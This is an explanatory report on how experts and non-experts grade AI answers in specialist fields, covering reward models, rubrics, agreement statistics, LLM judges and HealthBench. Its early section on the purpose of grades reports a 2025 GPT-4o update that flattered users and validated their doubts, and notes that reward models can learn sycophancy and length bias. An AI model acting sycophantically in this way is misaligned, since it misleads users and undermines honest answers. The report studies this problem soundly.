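# Expert and Non-Expert Judges of Specialized AI Answers

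## Who judges specialist answers, and how judgments are scored

Companies and researchers ask people to grade what AI models write about medicine, law, science and mathematics. A grader reads a question and a model's answer, then decides whether the answer is correct, how well it meets a list of requirements, or whether it is better than another answer. Some graders are doctors, lawyers or scientists. Many others are students, hired crowdworkers or ordinary chatbot users. Specialists are scarce and charge more, so it helps to know when their knowledge makes grades more accurate.

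### What the grades are for

Developers, buyers and researchers use grades to rank models. Developers also use them to train models, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use these to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

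The reward model commonly rests on a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer gets a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the scores to make the graders' recorded choices as probable as possible. If graders choose A over B three times out of four, A ends up about 1.1 points ahead. The formula uses only the graders' choices, not whether A is true.

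Random grading errors narrow the gap between two answers' scores, but with enough comparisons the better answer still scores higher. Consistent errors do more harm because they push scores in the same direction every time. If graders reliably pick the longer of two answers, the reward model gives credit for length and the language model learns to write longer answers. Length is a surface cue, a feature of wording or layout that influences graders but has no bearing on correctness. Lambert lists verbosity, formatting habits and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with their beliefs at the expense of truth) among the biases that pass easily from preference data to the finished model.

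OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it three days after release. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this, and that user feedback had probably amplified it by favouring agreeable answers. Before the launch, some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI followed the users' judgment. The testers were specialists in model behaviour, so the case is not evidence about doctors or lawyers, but it does show that a steady preference among ordinary users can shape a released product.

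Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that human feedback is often noisy, inconsistent or biased, especially on complex answers. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, they estimated how much individual pieces of feedback change a reward model's performance. They used these estimates to detect common biases among labelers and to steer labelers towards the judgments of experts.

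An LLM judge is a language model that grades answers in place of a person, and it can score thousands of answers cheaply. According to Lambert, LLM judges have taken over much of the scoring, but people still have to create the benchmarks and the correct labels. How well an LLM judge can replace specialists depends on the task. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared three models' scores with 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas. No model's scores correlated with the experts' above 0.35 on any dimension, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, all from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

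### Experts, near-experts and non-experts

A domain expert has trained and works in the field the answer is about. A near-expert has training in the wider field but not in the exact topic of the question, such as a cardiologist grading an answer about skin disease. A non-expert has no training in the field, so non-experts range from a physicist reading a legal memo to a member of the public who never studied past school.

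Published studies define expert judges differently. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, hired five specialists, four in computer science and one in mathematics, to judge long AI-written research reports. In the "near-expert" condition, the four computer scientists sorted existing questions as within, near or outside their expertise, and the researchers discarded those outside it. In the "deep-expert" condition, all five wrote new questions about subjects they knew very well, ideally from their own research, and judged the answers. The four computer scientists served in both conditions, so a doctorate alone would not have distinguished near experts from deep experts.

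Other projects use the word "expert" more loosely. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026) had "domain experts" judge AI-written literature surveys on 30 topics, nine of them outside computer science. The experts were two senior doctoral researchers and a research scientist, with backgrounds in language models and related parts of AI. The paper discloses that the researchers did not recruit a specialist for each topic or require the judges to verify every technical claim. On the nine outside topics, the judges were presumably experts in what a good survey looks like but not in the subject.

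Who counts as a non-expert varies even more. The usual reference point is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, while "highly skilled" non-experts got 34% after spending more than half an hour per question with free use of the web. Guessing would give 25%. *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, an article in the newsletter From the New World, points out that those non-experts were PhD candidates in other domains. In *RankLLM* (2026), the human evaluators were its two authors and 18 students, who ranged from associate-degree level to PhD candidates. Two of the students came from the arts and four from the humanities, and anyone could skip a specialised question they felt unqualified to answer. The thumbs-up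 data at OpenAI came from the general public. Because the non-experts differ so much, a gap between experts and non-experts in one of these studies can't be assumed to hold in another.

Some papers do not report who their raters were. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of language technology research from 2018 to 2025, sorts raters by whether they had specialised knowledge, some relevant background or a mixture of levels. It also has a category for papers that do not report what the raters knew, even though the task could require specialised knowledge.

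### How projects vet their raters

The simplest way to check expertise is to ask people what they know, but this can fail. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" in a sentence refers to one person or several. Crowdworkers who had declared themselves experts in the English language scored 68.5%, while other crowdworkers scored 69.0%. Local students with a background in the subject scored 80.8%. The researchers suspect that the recruitment platform's description of "English language" expertise did not make clear that they meant linguistics. If so, the label did not select people with the right knowledge, and the crowdworkers' similar scores are little evidence about whether such knowledge helps.

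Projects that need specialists usually combine several checks. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of 1,346 professional tasks from ByteDance, each expert needed at least three years of practical experience. Candidates then took an exam in their field and completed a trial task under the same instructions as the real work. At least one senior specialist reviewed each trial and either rejected weak ones or sent them back for revision. The pool included 183 people with legal qualifications and 163 with medical licences. For *MENLO* (2025), a study of how natural AI answers sound in 47 languages, an outside vendor verified each contributor's identity and location and required a certificate of fluency. The project's own expert annotators also had a 30-minute interview with a language specialist.

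A credential shows that a person knows the field, but judging answers may take more than that. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company Forum AI about its own method, calls domain knowledge necessary but not sufficient. The company also wants people who can separate evidence from interpretation and are used to having their conclusions challenged. It gives candidates for its panels some cases that already have scores and others that are deliberately ambiguous, then examines how thoroughly they reason, not whether they reach the company's verdict. In support, the paper cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that expert intuition is trustworthy where the environment has regularities to learn and the person has had long practice with feedback. By that standard, years of practice count for less in work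 where nobody finds out whether a judgment was right. The white paper does not test whether the selection procedure yields better graders.

Training can continue after selection. In *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a study of models that answer in Russian, expert panels collected sample texts for each criterion and showed annotators how to score them, with short written guidance for the ambiguous ones. Matching people to their subfields also matters. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests predictions of experimental results, recruited mostly people with doctoral degrees (74.4%) and still assigned each person only to subdomains that fitted their expertise. Otherwise a low human score might reflect a biologist's unfamiliarity with a particular branch of biology.

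### Answer keys, rubrics and preferences

The most direct way to grade an answer is to compare it with a key, the answer recorded as correct. A person with little training can often use a key to mark a multiple-choice question or a numerical result, so most of the expertise goes into writing the key. An error in the key affects every grade based on it. GPQA's experts scored 65%, or 74% when the researchers discounted mistakes that the experts recognised on reviewing their wrong answers.

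Many professional questions have no single right answer. Salinas (2026) points out that an AI physics tutor's answer can be checked against one correct solution, but that many important subjects have no such solution.

For open-ended work, specialists can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader marks as met or not met. Most Xpertbench tasks have between 15 and 40 criteria, and each must cover a single requirement that can be judged true or false. Language models draft the criteria from an expert's model answer, experts rewrite them, and at least one more expert from the same domain reviews them. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 10. If a hypothetical tax memo is graded on three criteria with weights 10, 6 and 4, and it meets the first and last, it earns 14 of 20 points, or 70%. Physicians have written similar rubrics for medical answers.

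Some rubrics are scored on a scale instead of yes-or-no. In *ResearchQA* (2025), experts used a five-point scale to rate how fully an answer covered each item. They judged an item completely covered 12.3% of the time, while the LLM judge GPT-4.1-mini did so 26.0% of the time, so a rubric alone evidently does not make a lenient grader strict.

Rubric grades can also serve as rewards in training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compared a model trained on an LLM judge's overall scores with one trained on scores against human-written rubrics. The rubric-trained model scored 62.2 versus 51.3 on one test, but only 79.9 versus 79.1 on another. Human-written rubrics also did better than rubrics written by a language model, often by a significant margin.

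A pairwise preference is a judgment of which of two answers is better. It suits long reports, where a grader may find it hard to give an absolute mark but easy to see that one report is more useful. Hwang and colleagues note that graders also don't have to learn exact definitions of each criterion. However, a preferred answer can still be wrong. ResearchQA let experts choose "tie" or "both bad" as well as left or right, which records the cases where neither answer is good enough.

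### Wrong verdicts, and agreement between graders

A grader who passes or fails answers can pass a wrong one, which is a false acceptance, or fail a correct one, which is a false rejection. The overall share of correct verdicts can hide how often each error occurs. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, a grader who passes all 100 is right 90% of the time but has accepted every wrong answer.

False acceptances and false rejections affect training differently. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) covers software agents that earn a reward when a vision-language model judges that they have finished a task. False acceptances reward failed attempts and so reinforce the wrong behaviour, while false rejections mostly make rewards rarer and slow learning. The same reasoning holds for any pass-or-fail reward, including one from a person. False rejections could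 do more harm if they consistently affected one kind of correct answer, because the model would then learn to avoid it.

To count either error, someone has to know which answers are correct. Where nobody does, researchers often fall back on inter-rater agreement, how often two graders give the same verdict on the same answer. The raw percentage flatters graders who pass nearly everything, since they would often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of chance-corrected agreement, allows for this:

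κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Take two invented graders who each pass 180 of 200 answers:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| Grader A fails | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The two graders agree on 170 answers, or 85%. If each had passed 90% of answers at random, both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both would fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. It is so low because, as the table shows, at least one grader failed 35 of the answers, but both failed only five of those.

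*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary eye specialists who judged whether dogs were fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, or 88%, but kappa was 0.18 because both had passed almost every eye. When the researchers altered the data to make passes and fails about equally common, while keeping agreement at 88%, kappa rose to 0.77. A low kappa can thus come from lopsided verdicts as well as careless graders, and comparing kappas between studies with different pass rates is risky. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on passes and on fails separately. For the left eyes, these were 94% and 22%.

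Even raw agreement depends on how researchers count ties. Hwang and colleagues hired experts whose agreement on pairwise preferences was 55.0% when a tie from one expert and a winner from the other counted as a disagreement, and 82.9% when such cases received half credit. No measure of agreement can show that graders are right, because graders who share a misconception will agree with each other.

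### Answering, spotting errors and preferring

Studies of expertise often measure one ability and draw conclusions about another. GPQA's scores, 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, measure how well people answer questions. The non-experts seldom found the right answer, but they might still have been able to notice a mistake in someone else's answer. A reader who could not work out the dose of a drug might still see that an answer gives it in milligrams in one line and grams in the next, and a clinician who would prescribe the right dose could miss that slip when skimming a long, fluent reply.

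Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses this gap in language models and distinguishes several kinds. Many computational problems have solutions that are hard to find but quick to verify, and people can recognise great prose without being able to write it. These gaps don't guarantee that a non-expert can check a specialist answer, because verifying a legal claim, for example, may take as much knowledge as making it.

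Models have moved far ahead at answering questions. On GPQA Diamond, a harder selection of 198 questions, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a best score of 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra, beside the experts' 65%. However, the experts' score comes from the full GPQA set, while the Diamond questions are ones that both expert annotators had answered correctly, so the two scores do not measure the same thing. Neither score shows how well an expert would catch the errors that such a model still makes.

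Error-spotting needs its own test, in which graders decide whether an answer is right. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), 19 undergraduates judged a model's answers to competition-level mathematics problems, some with the model's justification and some without. The students had passed a placement test in mathematics and English reading, so they were not typical of the general public. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), a study of people who took a test with an AI assistant, experts were more likely than non-experts to recognise and ignore the assistant's hallucinations (confident false statements). The paper reports this as a qualitative observation and gives no detection rate.

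When people choose the better of two answers, they can weigh many qualities at once, and correctness may be only one of them. Hwang and colleagues had the same experts rank reports overall and rate each report on separate criteria. One expert's rankings most closely followed their own ratings for relevance and coverage, while another's gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. The researchers then compared both kinds of judgment with an LLM judge's coverage scores. In the near-expert condition, the judge agreed with the experts' overall preferences in 25% of pairs and with their coverage ratings in 58%. Comparing the judge only with the preferences would have made it look almost unable to assess coverage.

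## What domain knowledge adds when an answer is checked

To check a specialist answer, a grader recalls what a good answer would contain, notices what this one leaves out, tests the claims that look doubtful and weighs how much each mistake matters. Some of this needs little training, since any patient person can compare a quoted figure with its source. But a grader who has never heard of a drug interaction won't notice that an answer omits it, and knowing the field also helps a grader decide which figures to check.

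### Three physicians, the same 70 questions

Hannover Medical School in Germany runs a drug information centre that answers doctors' questions about medicines, nearly always about a particular patient. Physicians and pharmacists draft each reply, and a senior physician approves it. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) put 70 consecutive questions from 2023 to ChatGPT, in the original German and without further instructions. The chatbot ran GPT-3.5, in versions from May to September 2023. That model and its error rates are long out of date, but the differences between the people who graded its answers are still informative.

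Three physicians compared the two replies to each question without being told which was which. The physician labeled "beginner" was a resident in internal medicine and clinical toxicology with one year of experience, the "advanced" one was a resident in internal medicine with four years, and the "expert" was a specialist in clinical pharmacology with 23. The residents were near-experts, so the study had no non-experts.

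| Evaluator | Preferred the physicians' reply | Found a factual error in the chatbot's reply | Found a factual error in the physicians' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 98.6% | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| Advanced | 97.1% | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| Expert | 100% | 55.7% | 17.1% |

The evaluators nearly always chose the same reply, but they often disagreed about errors. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that can handle more than two evaluators, was 0.94 for preference and 0.49 for errors. The researchers treated anything below 0.667 as insufficient agreement. The alpha for errors and the published counts together imply that the three evaluators disagreed about errors in about 43 of the 140 replies.

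The better reply was easy to pick in this case. All three evaluators gave the physicians' replies a median of 5 out of 5 for quality of information and the chatbot's a median of 2. The evaluators, who all co-authored the paper, could also tell which reply came from the chatbot in at least 98.6% of cases. Any shared distrust of AI advice would have pushed their preferences the same way, so their near-unanimity probably overstates how well a first-year resident can pick the better of two closely matched replies.

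The error counts don't rise steadily with experience, since the resident with four years found fewer errors than the resident with one. The specialist found the most, and the researchers concluded from this that detecting errors reflected expertise. But with only one person at each level, a stricter specialist would produce the same pattern. The specialist also faulted three times as many of the physicians' replies as the beginner did, and the evaluators' comments show that they sometimes counted omissions as errors. Nobody independently established which replies were wrong, so the specialist may have caught real mistakes that the residents accepted, or may have rejected replies that were good enough.

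The graders' disagreement over individual replies matters more for some uses of the grades than for others. The gap between the chatbot's and the physicians' error rates was 40 percentage points according to the beginner and 39 according to the specialist, so either person alone would have ranked the physicians well ahead. But a hospital using the grades to block bad replies before they reached a ward would have blocked different replies depending on whom it asked.

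### Recalling what a good answer must contain

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked experts, non-experts and five language models to write criteria for what they would expect of an answer. The experts were five registered dietitians and five school mathematics teachers, who wrote criteria for questions in their own fields. The ten non-experts were five people who had received nutrition advice and five who had had help from a tutor or teaching assistant. All participants, including the models, wrote criteria after seeing only the question, then revised them after reading three AI answers.

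One question was about a breakfast cereal. A dietitian wanted the answer to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and for protein. A former client wanted to see every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. A language model's requirement was a detailed assessment of the added sugar. An answer that recommended a poor cereal could meet the client's and the model's requirements, but not the dietitian's. On a question about weight loss, a dietitian ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, while a former client asked for examples of high-protein, low-sugar foods.

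The non-experts cared more about layout and plain language than the experts did, and asked for bullet points, headings and steps that were easy to follow. None of the dietitians or teachers listed visual formatting as a criterion before reading the answers, though they added such criteria afterwards. The three groups' criteria became more alike after the reading because everyone was writing about features of the same texts.

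Reading the answers also prompted the dietitians and teachers to add corrections. After one answer suggested a paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion against both. The models mostly described what was already in the answers. One model added that a good answer should explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, a term that a dietitian wanted left out. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that reading answers can shift an expert's standards, which is a reason to have experts write criteria before they see the answers. The researchers compared the criteria but did not test whether grading with the experts' list gives more accurate results.

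Once experts have written their knowledge into a rubric, other graders can apply it fairly well. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, two experts and several LLM judges marked which expert-written criteria the answers to 101 tasks met. Cohen's kappa between the two experts was 0.59. Average kappa with the experts was 0.60 for each of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and 0.54 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The judges only had to check whether each listed item was in the answer, because the rubric already specified what the answer should contain.

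Experts working alone can also leave things off the list. Hwang and colleagues asked their five specialists to compare three rubrics for each of 25 research questions. People wrote one, a language model wrote another from its general knowledge, and a model made the third by merging key points from several AI-written reports. The merged rubric won 70% of its comparisons, the general-knowledge rubric 40% and the human-written one 28%. The specialists were judging coverage and usability, so a long list had an advantage, but they evidently recognised important points that the human writers had left out. Expertise seems at least as useful for approving a list as for drafting one.

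### Noticing what is missing

A wrong statement on the page might make a reader suspicious, but an omission gives no such signal. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded conversations, reports that clinicians' checks cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the checker has to recognise what is absent.

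In medicine, omissions can be the most dangerous errors. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 29 board-certified physicians, 23 of them specialists or subspecialists, made 12,747 judgments about whether possible actions in real consultation cases would help or harm the patient. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which summarises the results for 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

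Knowing a subject well can turn a vague sense that something is missing into a specific objection. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center judged AI answers about papers they had written themselves. One question was about the trial runs of a microphone array before its deployment. A model developer on the research team noticed that the answer lacked crucial information. The scientist who had written the paper could say that it left out the main trial, which had taught the array team most of what they learned about improving the array.

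Another answer listed all four kinds of measurement that the scientists had made on their microphones, but left out the sound level and frequency at which they had calibrated sensitivity. A reader can't interpret the result without those details, yet the list would have looked complete to an outsider. One of the scientists worried that readers who didn't know a paper would have no way to tell that an answer had ignored a whole section of it.

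Even an expert will not see every gap. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts and language models listed the limitations of research papers on microbes and cancer. The models' lists tended to overlap with one another, while the experts generally named different limitations that complemented each other, so any one expert's list was incomplete.

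### Testing the claims that look doubtful

The main part of the NASA study shows which claims experts choose to test. Ten scientists with 10 to 45 years of research experience each picked three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions about them. Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model from 2023, answered from the text of the papers. In two-hour sessions, the scientists first commented freely on the answers, then rechecked them with a checklist based on errors that an earlier group had found.

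All ten scientists compared the answers with their papers and were strict about numbers, tables and equations. Without prompting, only one checked whether the citations were correct. The counts below are the number of scientists who identified each kind of error at each stage.

| Kind of error | In free comments | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missing the paper's main point | 8 | 1 |
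| Misunderstanding the question | 8 | 1 |
| Inventing citation details | 1 | 8 |

(For citations, the paper's running text names only five of the eight scientists.)

The scientists knew these papers better than anyone, which helped them find errors of substance but not invented page numbers and journal titles. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists didn't know language models often fabricate citations, and that checking references is tedious in a timed session. No comparison group reread the answers without the checklist, so some of the gain may come from the second reading. Still, a non-expert with the same checklist could presumably look up the references, since that takes only a library catalogue and some patience.

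Martin-Boyle and colleagues expect that software could partly take over checking citations, page and table numbers, and mathematical notation. They think catching false technical explanations, missed main points and misunderstood questions will still require people who know the field. They did not test either prediction, and current models are far stronger than the one they studied.

The false technical explanations were hard to spot because they were internally consistent. Asked about "BVI noise", the model took the abbreviation to mean "boundary value problem" instead of "blade vortex interaction" and built a coherent explanation on that mistake. Asked what a diffractive optic is, it listed diffraction alongside reflection, refraction and absorption as ways the device alters light. The scientist objected that a diffractive optic, as its name suggests, works by diffraction and not by the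 other three. A non-expert could have looked up either point quickly, but would first have needed a reason to doubt it.

Claims are easier to check when their sources are attached. In a follow-up study by Hwang and colleagues, 15 researchers in AI and language technology read 80 claims from AI-written reports beside excerpts from the cited papers. They agreed with an LLM judge 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge had accepted a claim that the researcher had not. The study included no non-experts, so it is unclear how much of the researchers' strictness came from knowing the field rather than from reading carefully.

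Experts also miss mistakes that have little to do with their subject. In the study of papers on microbes and cancer, a human evaluator found four errors in how the papers presented their results. The language models found only one of these, a miscalculated percentage, but GPT-5 found three errors that the evaluator missed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found two.

### Weighing how much an error matters

A count of errors gives a misspelt drug name the same weight as a lethal dose. In the drug-counselling study, one further investigator picked the three errors they considered most clinically relevant from the physicians' replies, and another did the same for the chatbot's. The chatbot had described tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. It had also recommended monitoring a group of blood thinners with INR, a clotting test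 that is unsuitable for them. The three errors picked from the physicians' replies were all omissions, such as not mentioning that ramipril and potassium together can raise blood potassium too far.

The investigators had to know what each drug does to rank these mistakes. A patient who received insulin for pain would stay in pain and could develop dangerously low blood sugar, whereas close monitoring could have caught the problems that the physicians left out. The ranking was subjective, and Krichevsky and colleagues did not assess potential harm systematically. Their contrast between a chatbot that invents information and physicians who leave information out may not apply to newer systems, in which omissions make up a large share of severe errors.

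In psychology and dietetics, an answer may do harm through its effect on the person reading it. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten clinical psychologists and ten registered dietitians to choose the better answer in pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the person what condition they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms. Another preferred a short answer because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and too much information could cause needless worry. A dietitian faulted an answer to someone with diabetes for not conveying the dangers of a ketogenic diet.

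An LLM judge, GPT-4, evaluated the same pairs. Its explanations often repeated details from the answers and omitted the problems the experts considered serious. It tended to equate clarity with thoroughness, whereas the experts wanted simple language and only as much detail as a client could use.

### How closely experts and non-experts match an LLM judge

The 2024 study has often been cited for the claim that LLM judges resemble ordinary users more than experts. For each field, ten crowdworkers without specialist training also compared the same answers. GPT-4 agreed with the crowdworkers 80% of the time, with the dietitians 68% and with the psychologists 64%.

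Those figures mix two versions of the judge, however. The 80% comes from a standard prompt, while the 68% and 64% come from a prompt that told GPT-4 to act as an expert. The like-for-like figures are:

| Prompt given to GPT-4 | Crowdworkers, both fields | Dietitians | Psychologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Act as an expert | 76% | 68% | 64% |

The gap is 16 to 20 percentage points with the standard prompt and 8 to 12 with the expert prompt. The experts agreed with one another 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health, so even a model that judged exactly like a typical dietitian would have agreed with the other dietitians less than 80% of the time. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that models lean towards ordinary users' preferences because developers train them mostly on those preferences. That is plausible, but the study did not test it.

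More recent LLM judges can come closer to specialists. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two judges, one from the Qwen family and one from the Claude family, rated AI emotional-support replies on three qualities. Their kappa with the average of two clinically trained raters was between 0.63 and 0.72. Non-experts agreed poorly even with each other, scoring between 0.08 and 0.27 on a related measure. Averaging two experts' ratings smooths out their individual quirks, which makes the average easier to match than either expert's ratings. The judges also scored specific qualities rather than choosing an overall favourite, so newer models are only one possible reason for the better result.

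Disagreement among experts limits what we can learn by comparing other judges with them. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts judged each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. GPT-5.5 matched an individual expert's choice 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time. With only 50 judgments, the 68% figure could lie between 54% and 80%. A judge that tracks the majority will often agree with individual experts more than they agree with each other, without being better informed than any of them.

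Hwang and colleagues tested depth of knowledge more directly by comparing their near-expert condition with the deep-expert one, in which the specialists wrote their own questions. In both, each specialist scored the reports on relevance, coverage and two measures of citation quality, and the researchers compared the average scores with those of an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge agreed with the near-experts on 66.7% of pairs and with the deep experts on 58.7%. They concluded that an LLM judge can estimate how a general researcher would see a report but can't yet reproduce a deep expert's assessment.

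That conclusion rests on 40 agreements out of 60 pairs against 44 out of 75, from four and five people respectively. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. The questions differed between the conditions too, and so did one of the AI systems that wrote the reports. The separate criteria also point in different directions:

| Criterion | Judge's agreement with near-experts | Judge's agreement with deep experts |
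|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Share of citations that support their claims | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Share of claims that citations fully support | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Only the last criterion fits the overall result well. The researchers suggest that people who know a literature closely have firmer expectations about how much support a claim needs. On relevance, deeper knowledge brought the specialists' assessments closer to the judge's.

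The researchers then returned to 151 passages on which a specialist and the judge had disagreed about relevance. They showed the specialists the judge's reasons where available and let them keep their own verdict, switch to the judge's or call the difference subjective. The specialists kept their verdict 15–17% of the time, both as near-experts and as deep experts. They switched to the judge's verdict significantly more often as near-experts, and called the difference subjective more often as deep experts.

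A near-expert who switches to the judge's grade may have learned something true or been swayed by a fluent explanation, and no independent check established which. Either way, if a project shows near-experts the judge's reasons before recording their grades, agreement could rise even though the judge has not improved. Hwang and colleagues advise recruiting deep experts when a criterion depends on the details of a topic, and having them write their own questions. They consider near-experts the more reliable comparison when an LLM judge is meant to stand in for general users.

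## Physicians as judges of medical answers

The comparison of near-experts with deep experts relied on five specialists. Medical studies have involved far more experts, mainly because OpenAI has recruited more than 260 physicians to describe what a good medical answer contains. Physicians have written criteria, marked answers against them, edited models' answers and written competing answers, and they have done some of these jobs better than others.

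### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench, a public test of medical answers, in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations in which a lay person or a health professional consults a chatbot. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, some of the conversations were synthetic and others came from people deliberately trying to make models fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that they cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. Each conversation ends with a user message, and the model under test writes the next reply.

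The standard for that reply comes from 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. They wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with a median of 11 criteria, and *ClinConsensus* (2026) counts 48,562 criteria in total. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a good reply avoids, such as a dangerous suggestion. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reused HealthBench rubrics to grade 3,474 of the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. About 30% of the criteria it applied described content to avoid.

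GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, reads each reply and marks every criterion as met or not met. The score is then

score = points of all criteria met / total points of the positive criteria

Suppose a man writes that he has felt pressure in his chest for an hour. An invented rubric gives 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 7 for asking about breathlessness and 3 for plain language, and subtracts 8 for suggesting that he wait until morning. A reply that tells him in plain language to call an ambulance earns 13 of 20 points, or 65%. If the reply adds that he could see how he feels in the morning, its score drops to 5 of 20, or 25%.

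Because the points are added together, a reply can make up for a serious gap with several small merits. ClinConsensus, a Chinese medical test, limits this by using 30 criteria for every case and giving no points to an answer that meets fewer than ten.

HealthBench also includes a second dataset, which OpenAI used to check the grading. Here physicians had the much narrower task of marking whether a model's answer met a single criterion. The dataset covers 29,511 answers and 60,896 physicians' marks, so about two physicians judged each answer. The criteria came from a list of 34 that apply to many conversations, such as whether the reply sends the user to emergency care when needed.

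OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 matched the physicians' marks about as well as the physicians matched each other. GPT-4.1 is therefore a fair substitute for one more physician, but the physicians' disagreements determined the level it had to reach. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses those disagreements.

OpenAI also publishes scores on a part of the test that uses only criteria validated by at least two physicians. It reports that GPT-4o scored 32.0% on the full test and GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored 67.2%. On the validated part, they scored 88.7% and 95.7%. Most of the gap between the two models therefore comes from criteria that a second physician did not validate. Those criteria may be more detailed and demanding, or some of them may reflect one physician's preferences.

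*GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival test built from clinical guidelines, objects that HealthBench's physicians weighted their criteria without giving reasons and that the criteria have no formal link to medical evidence. A peer reviewer for *Nature Medicine* similarly complained that nobody really knows how accurate the physicians were.

### Physicians as editors of a model's answer

OpenAI used HealthBench to test physicians as well as models. Some physicians replied to the benchmark's conversations unaided, while others tried to improve replies written by models. The unaided replies scored lowest. Physicians' edits raised the scores of replies from September 2024 models, but not those of replies from April 2025 models, which included o3 and GPT-4.1.

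HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) quotes OpenAI's announcement that its models "already outperform experts in writing responses". OpenAI also acknowledged that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies. In a clinic, a doctor can ask one question and wait for the answer before deciding what to say. A written reply that only asks a question earns few points, because the HealthBench rubric gives credit for everything useful in one message.

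The editors started from a full reply, so they didn't have this handicap. o3 scored 59.8% on the full test, which means its replies lacked things worth about 40% of the available points that the physicians who wrote the rubrics had asked for. The physicians who edited April 2025 answers did not, on balance, add those things.

There are several possible reasons. Readers of a fluent, nearly complete reply may accept its choice of topics. The editors may have corrected real mistakes but cut other passages that earned points. Or they may have disagreed with the rubric writers about what the user needed. OpenAI's scores do not distinguish between these explanations. An average can also hide the most important corrections, because removing a fatal dose from one reply barely changes the mean of thousands.

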